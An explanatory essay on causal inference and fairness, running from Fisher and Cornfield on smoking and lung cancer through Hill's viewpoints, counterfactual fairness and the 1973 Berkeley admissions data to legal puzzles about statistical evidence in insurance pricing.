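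Even a gene strongly linked to both smoking and lung cancer would usually explain only part of the correlation between them. Suppose that 90 per cent of smokers and 10 per cent of non-smokers carried the gene, and that it multiplied the risk of lung cancer by ten. If smoking itself had no effect, smokers would have only 4.8 times the risk of non-smokers (9.1 / 1.9). The observed ratio was 10.7. Ding and VanderWeele calculated that, for a gene with three variants to explain this, its links with smoking and with cancer, measured as ratios, would both have to be at least 10.7, and the stronger would have to be about 41. Heavy smokers had about 60 times the risk of non-smokers, according to Zwahlen, so to explain their risk the gene would have to be at least 60 times as common among them as among non-smokers.

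The inequality shows how strong a confounder would have to be to account for the link between smoking and cancer. It does not prove that smoking causes cancer, because somebody still has to judge whether a confounder that strong is likely. Cornfield and colleagues thought it was unlikely. In their summary, which the statistician Milo Schield reproduces, they wrote that "no such agent has been found or suggested".

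Later research supported their judgement. Zhang and Small's *Stochastic Sensitivity Analysis for Matched Observational Studies* (2026) cites a study that matched 36,975 smokers with similar non-smokers. Of the pairs in which exactly one man died of lung cancer, the smoker died in 110 and the non-smoker in 12. The ratio is 9.17, with a 95 per cent confidence interval of 5.04 to 18.28, so a gene would have to be at least five times as common among smokers to explain the difference, even allowing for sampling error. Geneticists have since found a variant that affects both smoking and lung cancer, much as Fisher suspected. But among people who smoke the same amount, two copies of it multiply the odds of lung cancer by only 1.7.

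The same reasoning weakens Fisher's argument about inhaling. His counts imply that smokers who did not inhale had roughly 1.4 times the risk of those who did. To explain that difference, a hidden factor would have to be at least 1.4 times as common among non-inhalers as among inhalers. To explain the smoking correlation, it would have to be at least nine times as common among smokers as among non-smokers, so it was reasonable to take that correlation more seriously.

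Marital status also does badly on this test. In the 13-country study of road collisions, married people's odds of a collision were 0.70 times those of single people, so single people's odds were about 1.4 times as high. Suppose that 60 per cent of single people and 30 per cent of married people were careless, and that carelessness quadrupled the risk. That alone would make single people's risk about 1.5 times that of married people. Nobody has shown that the real figures are close to these, but they are easy to believe, unlike the gene that Fisher needed.

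A weak correlation can still be causal. The epidemiologist Jan Vandenbroucke, in a commentary that Schield excerpts, complains that later researchers turned Cornfield's argument around and dismissed any risk ratio below 3. A strong correlation can also mislead, as Pauling discovered. He and Cameron had matched patients on age, sex and type of tumour, but not on how far the disease had progressed. Zhang and Small advise judging a correlation's size against the confounders that a study has already taken into account.

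The strength of the evidence can also depend on when researchers collect it. In *The Role of Measured Covariates in Assessing Sensitivity to Unmeasured Confounding*, Dalal, Horng and colleagues (2026) used American health surveys to predict who smoked from age, race, education and poverty. Given one male smoker and one male non-smoker, their model would have identified the smoker 61 per cent of the time in 1971–74 and about 70 per cent in 2015–16. Smoking has become much more closely tied to poverty. Surveys measure poverty imperfectly, so in recent data more of its effect on health can be mistaken for an effect of smoking. A researcher with only the recent data would have a weaker case that smoking harms health, even though this is now well established.

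### Hill's nine viewpoints

Besides using the inequality, Cornfield and colleagues answered an objection from the physician and statistician Joseph Berkson, who had suggested that the studies might have recruited unrepresentative groups of smokers and non-smokers. They replied that, if so, the gap in death rates should have narrowed over time as the effects of selection wore off. Zwahlen reports that the association with lung cancer became stronger instead.

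Hill (1965), in *The environment and disease*, turned this way of weighing different kinds of evidence into general advice. He declined to discuss the meaning of causation. For preventive medicine, the decisive question was whether a change in one thing would alter the frequency of the other. This is close to Woodward's question, but Hill did not require an intervention to answer it. He proposed nine viewpoints from which to examine a correlation. By the mid-1960s, the evidence on smoking satisfied most but not all of them.

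| Viewpoint | What to ask | Smoking and lung cancer |
|---|---|---|
| Strength | How large is the association? | About tenfold |
| Consistency | Do different studies agree? | Nearly all did |
| Specificity | Is the factor linked to one outcome only? | No, smokers died more often of many diseases |
| Temporality | Does the factor come first? | Cohort studies recorded smoking before the deaths |
| Biological gradient | Does more exposure bring more risk? | Yes, heavy smokers had the highest risk |
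| Plausibility | Is there a believable mechanism? | Smoke reaches the lungs, but the inhaling data did not fit |
| Coherence | Does it agree with other knowledge? | Lung cancer had risen with smoking, but faster in men, while smoking rose faster in women |
| Experiment | Does changing the factor change the outcome? | No trials, but people who gave up had lower death rates |
| Analogy | Do similar things have similar effects? | Asbestos dust also causes lung cancer |

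*Two Surgeon General's reports on smoking and cancer* gives the evidence on consistency that an official American committee considered in 1964. Of 25 studies comparing cancer patients with other people, 23 found a statistically significant association with smoking. In seven studies that followed people over time, smokers died of lung cancer at 4.9 to 20.2 times the rate of non-smokers.

Specificity shows why it would be a mistake to require all nine tests. Berkson found it incredible that smoking could cause so many diseases, and asked which disease it did not cause. Smoking does cause many diseases. As Poole observes, Berkson was right that the studies pointed to many, but wrong to treat this as a reason for doubt.

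Hill had warned against using the viewpoints as a checklist. He wrote that none of them could settle beyond dispute whether a correlation was causal, and that none was indispensable (quoted in Kleinberg, 2020, *On the use and abuse of Hill's viewpoints on causality*). Phillips and Goodman complain that people nevertheless cite Hill's paper almost exclusively as the source of the "Bradford-Hill criteria". *Causal Inference in Non-Allergic Asthma Associated with Obesity*, a 2026 review, attributes to Hill an exception for temporality that his sentence does not contain. The exception is sensible, since a cause cannot come after its effect.

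A disadvantage of Hill's approach is that it sets no threshold for calling a correlation causal. Two people can agree on the evidence about marital status under each of his viewpoints (a weak but fairly consistent association, a believable mechanism, no trials) and still disagree about whether marriage makes drivers safer.

### Why life insurers waited, and what they were charging for

Life insurers' mortality tables did not account for smoking until the 1980s. Barry and Charpentier blame the controversy that Fisher started, but the dates suggest that this is at most part of the explanation. The American committee declared smoking a cause of lung cancer in men in 1964, at least 15 years before the tables changed. Individual companies could have offered non-smokers a discount sooner, without waiting for a new standard table.

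Heart disease may account for some of the delay. In the study of American men that Poole cites, smokers had 94 more deaths per 100,000 a year than non-smokers from lung cancer, but 363 more from coronary artery disease, which is far more common. A life insurer pays whatever the cause of death, so coronary disease mattered nearly four times as much to the price. But smokers died of coronary disease at only 1.7 times the rate of non-smokers, and a confounder was much easier to imagine than for lung cancer. Some doctors suspected that emotional strain damaged the heart, and one survey had found that smokers were 2.6 times as likely as non-smokers to report very often feeling like smashing things.

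Poole argues that researchers could have ruled out bad temper as the explanation by looking at differences instead of ratios. Only 2.0 per cent of smokers and 0.8 per cent of non-smokers gave an answer indicating bad temper, a gap of 1.2 percentage points, while the gap in coronary deaths over the study was 1.3 points. Ding and VanderWeele reply that 1.2 and 1.3 are too close to support the conclusion without further assumptions. The US Surgeon General first described smoking as a cause of coronary disease without qualification in 1979. Smoker mortality tables followed within a few years, which suggests that insurers were waiting for that statement, but the timing alone does not establish this.

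If Fisher had been right, a surcharge on smokers would still have been accurate at first, but the correlation would have been less durable. Imagine 10,000 smokers, 90 of whom die of lung cancer over some period, and 10,000 non-smokers, 10 of whom do. An insurer offers a discount to non-smokers, and half the smokers quit, regardless of their genes. For simplicity, suppose quitting removes any risk that smoking itself creates.

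| | Before the discount | After, if a gene causes the excess deaths | After, if smoking causes them |
|---|---|---|---|
| Deaths among smokers | 90 of 10,000 | 45 of 5,000 | 45 of 5,000 |
| Deaths among non-smokers | 10 of 10,000 | 55 of 15,000 | 15 of 15,000 |
| Ratio of death rates | 9 | 2.5 | 9 |
| Total deaths | 100 | 100 | 60 |

If smoking causes the deaths, the discount saves 40 lives and smoking predicts death as well as it did before. If a gene causes them, the discount saves nobody, and smoking still predicts death but much less well, because people with the gene have moved into the cheaper non-smoking class. The insurer will then have to raise the price for non-smokers.

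If Fisher had been right, the argument about fairness would also have been different. People who defend higher prices for smokers usually say that smokers choose the risk and can reduce it by quitting. Under Fisher's explanation, quitting would have freed smokers from the surcharge but not from the risk of cancer. Barry and Charpentier point out that the underlying cause would then have been outside the customer's control, so in fairness insurers should not have been allowed to charge for it.

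## How values enter the choice of which cause counts

Smoking causes lung cancer, but it is never the only cause of a smoker's death. A genetic variant, asbestos at work, cigarette advertising and a late diagnosis may each have made a difference to the same death. Someone who names "the" cause has picked one of several factors that would all count as causes on Woodward's account. Philosophers call this causal selection. Nobody can decide which cause to pick just by gathering better evidence about what causes what.

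### One cause among many

John Stuart Mill thought people had no right to single out one condition as the cause of an event, because the real cause was the whole set of conditions that produced it. Many later philosophers of causation agree. Bebb and Beebee, in *Causal selection and egalitarianism*, call this concept of causation egalitarian. Under this concept, the flow of electricity to a laptop causes an email to be sent just as much as the person who clicks "send" does.

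Lawyers cannot be so even-handed, because they have to decide who pays. H. L. A. Hart and Tony Honoré's *Causation in the Law* (1959) gives the example of a famine in India. A peasant may say that the drought caused it. An international food authority may say that the cause was the government's failure to build up reserves, and treat the drought as a background condition. Both know that the famine required a drought and empty granaries. But the peasant takes the empty granaries for granted and sees the drought as abnormal, whereas the authority expects droughts and expects governments to prepare for them.

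The philosopher R. G. Collingwood had earlier connected the choice to what the speaker can control. In *An Essay on Metaphysics* (1940), he gives the example of a car that skids on a bend and overturns. Each person names as the cause the condition he could have changed: the driver blames the speed, the county surveyor blames the road surface and the manufacturer blames the car's design.

An insurer cannot rebuild a dangerous junction, but it can charge more to people who live near it. A road engineer would attribute the crashes to the road, while the insurer prices the risk as a fact about the customer. The price can still be accurate, but the insurer's list of risk factors reflects what insurers can act on as well as what makes people crash.

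The wording of a price can also contain an assumption about what is normal. In the Consumer Federation of America's test, GEICO quoted $81 more for a single woman than for the same woman if married. One can call this a surcharge for being single, which suggests that single people do something dangerous, or describe the same difference as a discount for being married, which suggests that married people do something safe.

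### Experiments on norms and blame

In 2008 the philosophers Joshua Knobe and Ben Fraser tested whether people's sense of what ought to happen affects their judgements about causes. Participants read about a philosophy department where administrative assistants are allowed to take pens from the receptionist's desk but professors must buy their own. Professor Smith and an assistant each take a pen. Later the receptionist needs to take an important message and has no pens left.

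Each participant rated one statement on a scale from 1 (strongly disagree) to 7 (strongly agree). Agreement averaged 5.2 for the statement that Professor Smith caused the problem and 2.8 for the statement that the assistant did, although both had taken a pen and the story gives no other reason to distinguish them.

In *Cause and Norm*, Hitchcock and Knobe (2009) explain the result by the alternatives people imagine. When something abnormal happens, people imagine the normal thing happening instead and ask whether the outcome would have changed. They readily imagine the professor obeying the rule, but not the assistant declining a pen that the rule allows. Hitchcock and Knobe argue that people combine what usually happens and what ought to happen into a single judgement of what is normal.

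They also think the habit is useful, because abnormal factors usually make better targets for intervention. Restoring normal conditions is more likely to work in other cases, and it does not require anyone to behave worse to compensate for someone else's misbehaviour. It is also less likely to disrupt arrangements that depend on everyone doing their own job.

According to a rival explanation, people in these experiments are really judging blame. The philosopher Julia Driver suggests that saying the assistant caused the problem may be strictly true, but misleading when the listener wants to know whom to blame. The psychologist Mark Alicke holds that disapproving of someone biases our judgement of what that person caused.

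Hitchcock and Knobe tried to separate the explanations with cases in which a norm is broken but nobody is to blame for the outcome. Their study had 3,422 participants, including 327 who were philosophy professors or had philosophy doctorates. In one story, a patient receives a drug only if a pharmacist and a doctor both sign for it. The doctor signs in breach of hospital policy, and the patient recovers. In another, a machine short-circuits because two wires touch the battery, though one of the wires is supposed to be elsewhere.

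| Candidate cause | All participants | Philosophers |
|---|---|---|
| Doctor who broke the policy | 3.9 | 5.3 |
| Pharmacist who followed it | 2.5 | 3.5 |
| Wire in the wrong place | 4.9 | 5.3 |
| Wire in the right place | 2.7 | 3.5 |

The drug story is weaker evidence than it looks. The doctor took a risk with a patient, so participants may well have disapproved of the doctor even though the outcome was good. Their average rating of 3.9 was also just below the midpoint of the scale, so on the whole they did not agree that the doctor caused the recovery. The wires case is more persuasive because it makes no sense to blame a wire.

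The basic finding has held up. In *Contextual dependence of the Knobe effect*, Houlihan, Xiao and Phillips (2024) call such asymmetries "highly replicable", but also report that the effect can reverse when people compare what happened with a different alternative. In *Norms Affect Prospective Causal Judgments*, Henne, O'Neill and colleagues (2021) extended the research from explanations of past events to judgements about the future, which are more like those an insurer makes.

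Hitchcock and Knobe's defence of the habit works best when people agree about the norm, as they do about where the wire should be. But the two also cite an experiment in which opponents and supporters of abortion rights reached different causal judgements about the same acts. People who disagree about whether women should stay at home, or whether adults should marry, may likewise accept the same data but disagree about causes.

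### Counterfactual fairness

Computer scientists who try to make algorithms fair face a similar choice, but their methods require them to write it down. They draw a diagram of how a protected trait affects other facts about a person, then say which of those effects a decision may reflect.

The strictest rule in common use comes from Kusner, Loftus and colleagues (2017), in *Counterfactual Fairness*. A prediction is counterfactually fair to someone if it would have been the same had that person belonged to a different group. Let *D* be the protected trait, *X* the other facts on record, *U* the background characteristics that nobody observes, and *Ŷ* the prediction. For every possible prediction *y* and every other group *d*′, the rule requires

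P(*Ŷ*<sub>D←d</sub>(*U*) = *y* | *X* = *x*, *D* = *d*) = P(*Ŷ*<sub>D←d′</sub>(*U*) = *y* | *X* = *x*, *D* = *d*)

To do the calculation, we infer the likely value of *U* from the person's record, change *D* in the model, update everything that *D* influences, and make the prediction again. A prediction always passes if it uses only things that *D* does not influence.

Kusner and colleagues illustrate the rule with car insurance. Aggressive drivers prefer red cars and have more accidents. Members of one race also prefer red cars but are no more aggressive than anyone else. An insurer that charges more for red cars will overcharge members of that race.

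The remedy is awkward, as an example with invented figures shows. Suppose an insurer scores how red each car is. The score equals the driver's aggression, which runs from 1 to 10, plus 2 if the driver belongs to the race that likes red. Expected costs are $100 per point of aggression. The two races are the same size, and each level of aggression is equally common in both. Two drivers of different races who both have an aggression of 5 each have expected costs of $500, but the car of the driver whose race likes red scores 7 and the other car scores 5.

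| Pricing method | Car scores 5 | Car scores 7 |
|---|---|---|
| Colour alone | $400 | $600 |
| Colour, with the correction by Lindholm and colleagues | $400 | $600 |
| Colour and race | $500 | $500 |
| Same price for everyone | $550 | $550 |

Only the last two methods are counterfactually fair. One openly uses race to subtract 2 from some customers' scores, which a law against pricing by race would forbid. The other discards information about aggression that predicts accidents. The correction stops an insurer from guessing race from colour, but it does not undo the effect of race on colour. It makes no difference to these two drivers because a score of 5 or 7 is equally common in both races, so an insurer cannot infer race from it.

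Researchers disagree about whether the red-car surcharge is proxy discrimination. *Unlawful Proxy Discrimination* (2024) reports a definition by Prince and Schwarcz, under which using a factor is proxy discrimination only if the factor predicts the outcome because the protected trait is causally linked to that outcome. The surcharge does not meet this definition, since race has no effect on accidents in the example. *What is Proxy Discrimination?* (2022) surveys definitions based on statistics, causes and intentions, and concludes that the term covers a cluster of related concerns.

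Counterfactual fairness can also forbid prices that many people would accept. If being a man leads people to drive more, a price based on mileage fails the test, because a man might have driven less had he been a woman. *Shortcomings of Counterfactual Fairness and a Proposed Modification* (2020) argues that a trait may acceptably influence a prediction through an intermediate factor, so a prediction can be fair without being counterfactually fair.

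A price based on mileage can pass or fail depending on a small difference in how the rule is worded. *Discrimination-free Insurance Pricing with Privatized Sensitive Attributes* describes the rule as changing the protected trait "while holding other factors constant", so the price passes if mileage is one of those factors. Kusner and colleagues hold constant only what the trait does not influence, so if the trait influences mileage, the price can change and fail the test.

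### Deciding which paths are allowed

Kilbertus, Rojas-Carulla and colleagues (2017), in *Avoiding Discrimination through Causal Reasoning*, allow for the judgement that some influences of a protected trait are acceptable. They call a variable "resolving" if the trait influences it "in a manner that we accept as non-discriminatory". A prediction shows unresolved discrimination if the trait affects it by any path that does not pass through a resolving variable.

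Their proxy variables work the other way round. A proxy, in their sense, is something the protected trait influences, such as a person's name, that we have decided should not affect the prediction. They test for proxy discrimination by intervention. For any two values *p* and *p*′ of the proxy *P*, the prediction *R* must satisfy

P(*R* | do(*P* = *p*)) = P(*R* | do(*P* = *p*′))

Deleting the proxy may not achieve this. Suppose employers' reactions to a certain name reduce the incomes of people who have it by $2,000 a year. A lender that ignores names but uses income would still penalise those applicants. To satisfy the equation, it would have to look at the name and add the $2,000 back to their income.

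The two tests treat unlabelled variables differently. Kilbertus and colleagues call the view behind resolving variables sceptical, because it treats every path from the protected trait as suspect until someone justifies it. The view behind proxies is benevolent, because it accepts every path until someone objects. Although neither label describes how mileage causes crashes, mileage passes the first test only if someone declares it resolving, and fails the second only if someone declares it a proxy.

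Kilbertus and colleagues also proved that no criterion based only on statistical relations among the variables can determine in general whether a prediction shows unresolved discrimination. Two causal diagrams can produce identical data even though only one contains the discrimination.

Path-specific methods let the modeller judge whole causal pathways instead of single variables. Nabi and Shpitser (2017), in *Fair Inference on Outcomes*, define discrimination as an effect of a sensitive trait along certain pathways. *Causal Conceptions of Fairness and their Consequences* (2022) gives the example of an admissions committee that accepts the effect of race through applicants' preparation for college, but rejects its effect through test scores that may reflect access to coaching. Another committee could agree with the same causal diagram but reject both effects.

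### Berkeley admissions in 1973

The standard example in this literature is graduate admissions to the 101 departments of the University of California, Berkeley, for autumn 1973. *Revisiting the Berkeley Admissions data* (Bhadane, Mooij and colleagues, 2025) reports that the university admitted 44.2 per cent of the 8,442 men who applied and 34.6 per cent of the 4,321 women. In 1975, the statistician Peter Bickel and two colleagues found that the gap mostly vanished within departments.

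The University of Pennsylvania's *Sex Bias in Graduate Admissions?* reproduces the figures for the six largest departments from a statistics textbook.

| Department | Men admitted | Women admitted | Men applying | Women applying |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| A | 62% | 82% | 825 | 108 |
| B | 63% | 68% | 560 | 25 |
| C | 37% | 34% | 325 | 593 |
| D | 33% | 35% | 417 | 375 |
| E | 28% | 24% | 191 | 393 |
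| F | 6% | 7% | 373 | 341 |
| All six | 45% | 30% | 2,691 | 1,835 |

Departments A and B, the easiest to enter, drew applications from 51 per cent of these men and 7 per cent of these women. Suppose each sex had applied to the six departments in the same proportions as all applicants together, and each department had admitted men and women at its actual rates for each sex. Then 39 per cent of the men and 43 per cent of the women would have been admitted. This apparent advantage for women comes entirely from department A, where only 108 women applied. Without that department, both figures are 33 per cent.

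We can also ask what would have happened if women had chosen the same departments but received the men's admission rates. The difference between the women's actual rate and this imagined one is called the natural direct effect:

Σ<sub>dept</sub> [P(admitted | dept, woman) − P(admitted | dept, man)] P(dept | woman)

The six departments admitted about 557 of the 1,835 women, and would have admitted about 556 at the men's rates. If nothing else influenced both the choice of department and the admission decision, the direct effect of sex was close to zero on average, and nearly all of the 15-point gap came from women's choice of department. But differences between departments cancel out in that average. Women were admitted at a much higher rate than men in department A and at a slightly lower rate in C and E.

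The statistician William Kruskal objected that something else might well have influenced both. Suppose that a department admits 80 per cent of well-prepared men but 60 per cent of well-prepared women, and 40 per cent of poorly prepared men but 20 per cent of poorly prepared women. If a quarter of the male applicants and three-quarters of the female applicants are well prepared, the department will admit exactly half of each sex. Its figures will look fair even though every woman has a worse chance than a man with the same preparation.

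Bhadane and colleagues took up this objection nearly fifty years later. They allowed for any unobserved factor that affected both the department an applicant chose and the decision, and asked whether the data could still reveal discrimination. For each department, their test takes the share of men who both applied there and got in, or the same share of women if it is larger. It does the same for those who applied there and were turned down, then adds the two figures. A total above 1 would prove that sex directly affected decisions, given their other assumptions. None of a million simulated draws based on the data gave a total above 1, and they concluded that the fairness of the admissions was undecidable.

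The test could hardly have given any other result. The total can exceed 1 only if the share of all men who applied to a department plus the share of all women who did is more than 1. At Berkeley the largest such sum was 0.44, in department C, which could have admitted every man and rejected every woman and still passed. Under such weak assumptions, a formula that Bhadane and colleagues reproduce places the effect of being a woman in department A only somewhere between an 84-point disadvantage and an 80-point advantage. It would be more informative to ask, as Cornfield did about smoking, how strong an unobserved factor would have to be to hide a given amount of discrimination, and whether anyone can think of one that strong.

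Even with perfect data on applicants' preparation, people could disagree about whether a difference in admission rates between men and women is unfair. Chiappa and Gillam (2018), in *Path-Specific Counterfactual Fairness*, wrote that the effect of sex through choice of department "is not unfair". Chiappa and Isaac (2019), in *A Causal Bayesian Networks Viewpoint on Fairness*, wrote that the effect could be fair or unfair. They suggested that rejecting more women because of the departments they chose might be fair when judging the college's responsibility, but unfair when judging society's if women had been discouraged from applying to other departments. It would also be unfair if the college had lowered admission rates in departments because women chose them.

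Both papers used the same figures from 1973. Evidence of what teachers told schoolgirls about mathematics would be relevant, but it could not settle whether Berkeley should have to compensate for what they said. The disagreement resembles the one about the famine. An admissions committee takes the pool of applicants as given, while a legislature can ask why the university offered so few places in the subjects women wanted to study.

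### Causal fairness in insurance pricing

Insurance researchers have borrowed some of these ideas, but many avoid having to agree on a causal diagram. *Fair Pricing in Long-Term Insurance* (2026) focuses on proxy discrimination, using Lindholm and colleagues' definition, which requires only statistical associations. It notes that actuarial methods based on fairness between groups most often aim for demographic parity, which requires predicted costs to be statistically independent of the protected trait.

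*α-Fair Insurance Pricing* (2026) describes a continuum between actuarially fair premiums and solidarity premiums. Actuarially fair premiums reflect every difference in expected losses, including differences due to sensitive traits. Solidarity premiums are the same for everyone with the same non-sensitive traits. *Discrimination-insensitive pricing* (2026) offers a method for cases with several protected traits at once. *Fairness-Aware Insurance Pricing* (2025) sorts the pricing rules of major jurisdictions by the type of discrimination or fairness each addresses.

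These methods still depend on judgements about which paths are fair. Demographic parity suits someone who considers every path from sex to the premium unfair, including the one through mileage. A solidarity premium that counts mileage as non-sensitive allows that path. An actuarially fair premium that uses both sex and mileage allows every path. A researcher who never draws a diagram makes the same choice when deciding which data column to call sensitive.

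Causal language in a regulation may not lead to a causal test. New York's financial regulator requires insurers to identify variables that "cause differences in outcomes" for protected classes. Huang and Hooker interpret this as a requirement to check for proxies, which a purely statistical test like theirs can do.

### Whether race or sex can be a cause

All of these models assume that race or sex can have effects. The statisticians Paul Holland and Donald Rubin denied that this makes sense. Under their slogan "no causation without manipulation", a factor counts as a cause only if an experimenter could in principle assign it. A researcher can give someone a drug or withhold it, but cannot change that person's race. Holland concluded in 1986 that attributes such as race and sex are not causes.

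Philosophers who follow Woodward and Pearl reply, as they do about the moon and the tides, that the intervention need only be possible in principle. This reply is less convincing for race, because we know what it would mean for the moon to be somewhere else. It is much less clear what we should change about a Black driver, and what we should leave alone, to imagine the same driver as white.

Some researchers therefore study something more manageable than race itself. Marianne Bertrand and Sendhil Mullainathan sent employers CVs with randomly assigned names that were typically Black or typically white. *Modeling Discrimination with Causal Abstraction* (Mossé, Schechtman and colleagues, 2025) reports that the CVs with white names received 50 per cent more invitations to interview. D. James Greiner and Rubin accordingly treat the decision-maker's perception of race as the cause. In 2016, Maya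 Sen and Omar Wasow proposed dividing race into components, such as skin colour, dialect and neighbourhood, some of which researchers can change or measure separately. Under this approach, Frederick Hoffman, who attributed Black Americans' higher mortality to race, would have had to say which component he meant.

These proposals are more useful for studying how people are treated than for studying what they do. Changing one answer on an insurer's online form can reveal whether sex affects the price, as it did for marital status at GEICO. But nobody can test whether sex affects accidents in this way, and an insurer would need to establish that effect to defend the price on causal grounds.

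Hu and Kohler-Hausmann (2020), in *What's Sex Got to Do With Fair Machine Learning?*, object to the causal diagrams themselves. A causal diagram assumes modularity, which means that one can change a single causal relationship without changing the others. An arrow from sex to choice of department therefore implies that sex is separate from the pattern of men applying to mathematics. In their view, that pattern is part of what sex is as a social status, so the relation is constitutive rather than causal, like that between a water molecule and its atoms.

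They compare it with religion. A diagram might show Catholicism causing people to attend Mass and to believe in the Pope's infallibility. Modularity would then imply that all Catholics could switch from Sunday Mass to Saturday services at a synagogue while Catholicism remained unchanged. An individual Catholic can skip Mass, but the religion would not survive losing everything that makes it distinctive.

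Hu and Kohler-Hausmann argue that the same facts explain why sex discrimination is a special wrong. A committee that rejected people with attached earlobes would be irrational, and perhaps unkind, but earlobes have no social meaning. Sex does, partly because of the patterns that a causal model treats as separate effects. If they are right, a direct effect of zero at Berkeley does not clear the university of discrimination, because the calculation excludes women's choice of department, which was part of what being a woman meant in 1973. Their argument does not show that the university discriminated either, since they accept that we would still need a moral theory to decide which treatment is wrong.

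Their argument is strongest against claims about whole populations. Making men and women equally likely to study mathematics might well change what sex means, but changing the sex recorded on one application would not, and Hu and Kohler-Hausmann agree that we can imagine altering one individual in this way. Their objection therefore does not rule out testing whether an insurer's price depends on the customer's sex. It is a stronger challenge to a claim about how much men would crash if they drove as little as women.

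Mossé and colleagues accept that race is socially constructed but argue that it can still be a cause. They give the example of a bird trained to peck at anything red. When it pecks at a crimson object, it does so because the object is crimson and also, described in less detail, because the object is red. Changing the object from red to blue would necessarily change its shade too, but redness still causes the pecking. They suggest that race is likewise a higher-level feature made up of more specific ones. On this view, race causes worse treatment if changing race, by changing the features that make it up, would change the treatment.

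Someone still has to decide which features those are. In the CV experiment, the researchers changed names but kept education the same. If attending Howard University, a historically Black institution, is part of what makes an applicant Black in an employer's eyes, an experiment should perhaps change the university as well, and it might then find more discrimination. Mossé and colleagues acknowledge that their model still requires such moral judgements and say that it makes them explicit.

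The same choice arises with sex and mileage. The plaintiffs of the 1980s treated mileage as separate from sex, so for them, comparing men and women who drove equally far isolated the effect of sex. Someone who thinks driving further is part of being a man in a particular society would say this comparison holds part of sex itself constant. Even if the two agreed about every accident, they would disagree about what "sex" covers, and therefore about whether an insurer that charges for mileage has stopped charging for sex.

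## Whether fairness requires a cause at all

Whether sex causes crashes matters to fairness only if it is unfair for insurers to set prices using a factor that merely correlates with crashes. Insurers have mostly relied on correlation, and many of their critics have assumed that this is wrong. Philosophers have looked for a reason why it would be wrong, and much of the discussion began with puzzles about evidence in court.

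### The gatecrasher, the blue bus and the red cab

In 1977 the philosopher L. Jonathan Cohen imagined a rodeo with 1,000 spectators, of whom only 499 have paid. The organisers sue one spectator with no evidence except these figures. The probability that this person did not pay is 50.1 per cent, and a plaintiff in a civil case usually has to show only that a claim is more likely than not. By that standard the organisers should win, and could win against all 1,000 spectators, including the 499 who paid, which hardly anyone thinks a court should allow.

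In a similar puzzle, a blue bus injures someone, and the only evidence against the defendant is that it runs four-fifths of the blue buses in town. The puzzle is loosely based on a 1945 Massachusetts case. Thomson (1986) points out in *Liability and Individualized Evidence* that the real plaintiff offered no statistics. Her evidence was that a carelessly driven bus had harmed her on Main Street, where the defendant had the only bus-line franchise. The court nevertheless complained that she had shown only "mathematical chances".

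Thomson gives a simpler version of the case. A weaving taxi forces Mrs Smith into a parked car. Nobody saw the taxi's colour, but six in ten of the cabs in town that night belonged to Red Cab and the rest to Green Cab. There is a 60 per cent chance that Red Cab was responsible, yet most people are uneasy about making the company pay.

Thomson suggests that they want evidence with an appropriate causal connection to the fact in dispute. A witness's report that the cab looked red would qualify, because the cab's being red would explain why it looked red. News that Red Cab had held a drunken party for its drivers that evening would also qualify, because the party would explain the accident. So would a report that a red cab with an apparently drunk driver hit a parked car four blocks further on, because the drunkenness would explain both crashes. Red Cab's share of the taxis in town has no such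 connection with this accident.

The extra evidence need not be more reliable than the figures. Thomson accepts that eyewitnesses are often wrong. Her concern is that a jury relying on the figures alone would be right only by luck. She compares such a jury to a man who knows his friend holds five of 100 lottery tickets. He can be 95 per cent sure the friend will lose, but he should not say "I know you will lose" and tell the friend to throw the tickets away. Jurors who find a defendant liable know that others will act on their word, so Thomson thinks they need something closer to a guarantee.

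She accepts some statistical evidence. Suppose a rejected job applicant shows that the racial make-up of an employer's workforce differs widely from that of the local population. An intention to discriminate would explain both the figures and the rejection, so the figures count as evidence about that applicant.

Taken literally, this test would let insurers use many factors that do not cause losses. The drunk driver's second crash did not cause the first, but it is good evidence because the two had a common cause. If caution leads people both to marry and to drive safely, being married is evidence of safe driving in the same way. The test excludes star signs, but it does not support critics who insist that a rating factor must cause the losses.

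The test also probably does not apply to prices. A court that rules against Red Cab asserts that one of its cabs caused the accident, which is false if the cab was green. An insurer that charges a driver $1,000 because one in ten similar drivers makes a $10,000 claim asserts only a probability, as the man with the lottery may do. If the driver has no accident, the price was still correct. Fröhlich and Williamson quote the insurance scholar François Ewald, who wrote that strictly speaking "there is no such thing as an individual risk", because risk becomes calculable only across a population.

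Insurers do sometimes judge what a person has already done. A company that refuses to pay a claim because people like the claimant often commit fraud is in the same position as the rodeo organisers, so Thomson's argument applies to it directly.

Another objection to the rodeo lawsuit applies more easily to prices. If the organisers could win on attendance figures alone, paying for admission would protect nobody from a lawsuit. A single driver can likewise complain that no amount of careful driving will remove a surcharge for being single.

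### Control and luck

Ronald Dworkin introduced the usual terms for this complaint in 1981. Option luck is how a deliberate gamble turns out, such as whether a share someone buys rises or falls. Brute luck is the outcome of a risk the person did not choose to take, such as being hit by a meteorite. A heavy smoker who develops lung cancer has arguably lost a gamble, whereas a non-smoker who develops it has had bad brute luck. Many philosophers have since argued that people should bear the losses from their own gambles and share the losses from bad brute luck.

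On this view an insurer does need a cause, because someone whose choice has no effect on a risk has not gambled on that risk. For example, a man who is not a heavy drinker might buy a football shirt because he likes the design. If a fifth of shirt buyers are heavy drinkers who each cost a life insurer $1,500 a year, and everybody else costs $500, shirt buyers cost $700 on average. If the insurer charges them all $700, this man pays $200 a year for other people's drinking. He chose the shirt, so he cannot complain that the factor was outside his control. The philosopher Kasper Lippert-Rasmussen identifies a different objection, that people should not suffer a disadvantage because of what others choose.

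But the argument from control also excludes many causes. Nobody chooses their age or an inherited illness, so an insurer that may charge only for risks people choose to take would have to ignore both.

It can also be hard to say what people have chosen. Crooked Timber's *Will big data lift the veil of ignorance?* gives the example of "food deserts" in poor neighbourhoods, where healthy food is hard to buy. An insurer that charged for a poor diet would partly be charging people for where they live. Some people also choose a risk for admirable reasons, for instance by moving to a dangerous district to help its residents, and it is not obvious that they should pay more for it.

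An argument about causes is sometimes an argument about what people deserve. *The Ideological Effects of Actuarial Practices* (Simon 1988) discusses a Los Angeles pension plan that required women to contribute more than men because women live longer on average. The legal scholar Lea Brilmayer and her colleagues argued that sex was not the real cause of the difference in lifespan, which they attributed partly to men's smoking and stressful jobs. They asked why men who looked after themselves should profit because other men "self-destruct". Simon infers that their interest in causes rested on an idea of what people deserve. He doubts that this idea can settle who should pay, because the costs of things like road accidents and air pollution have causes but call for collective solutions.

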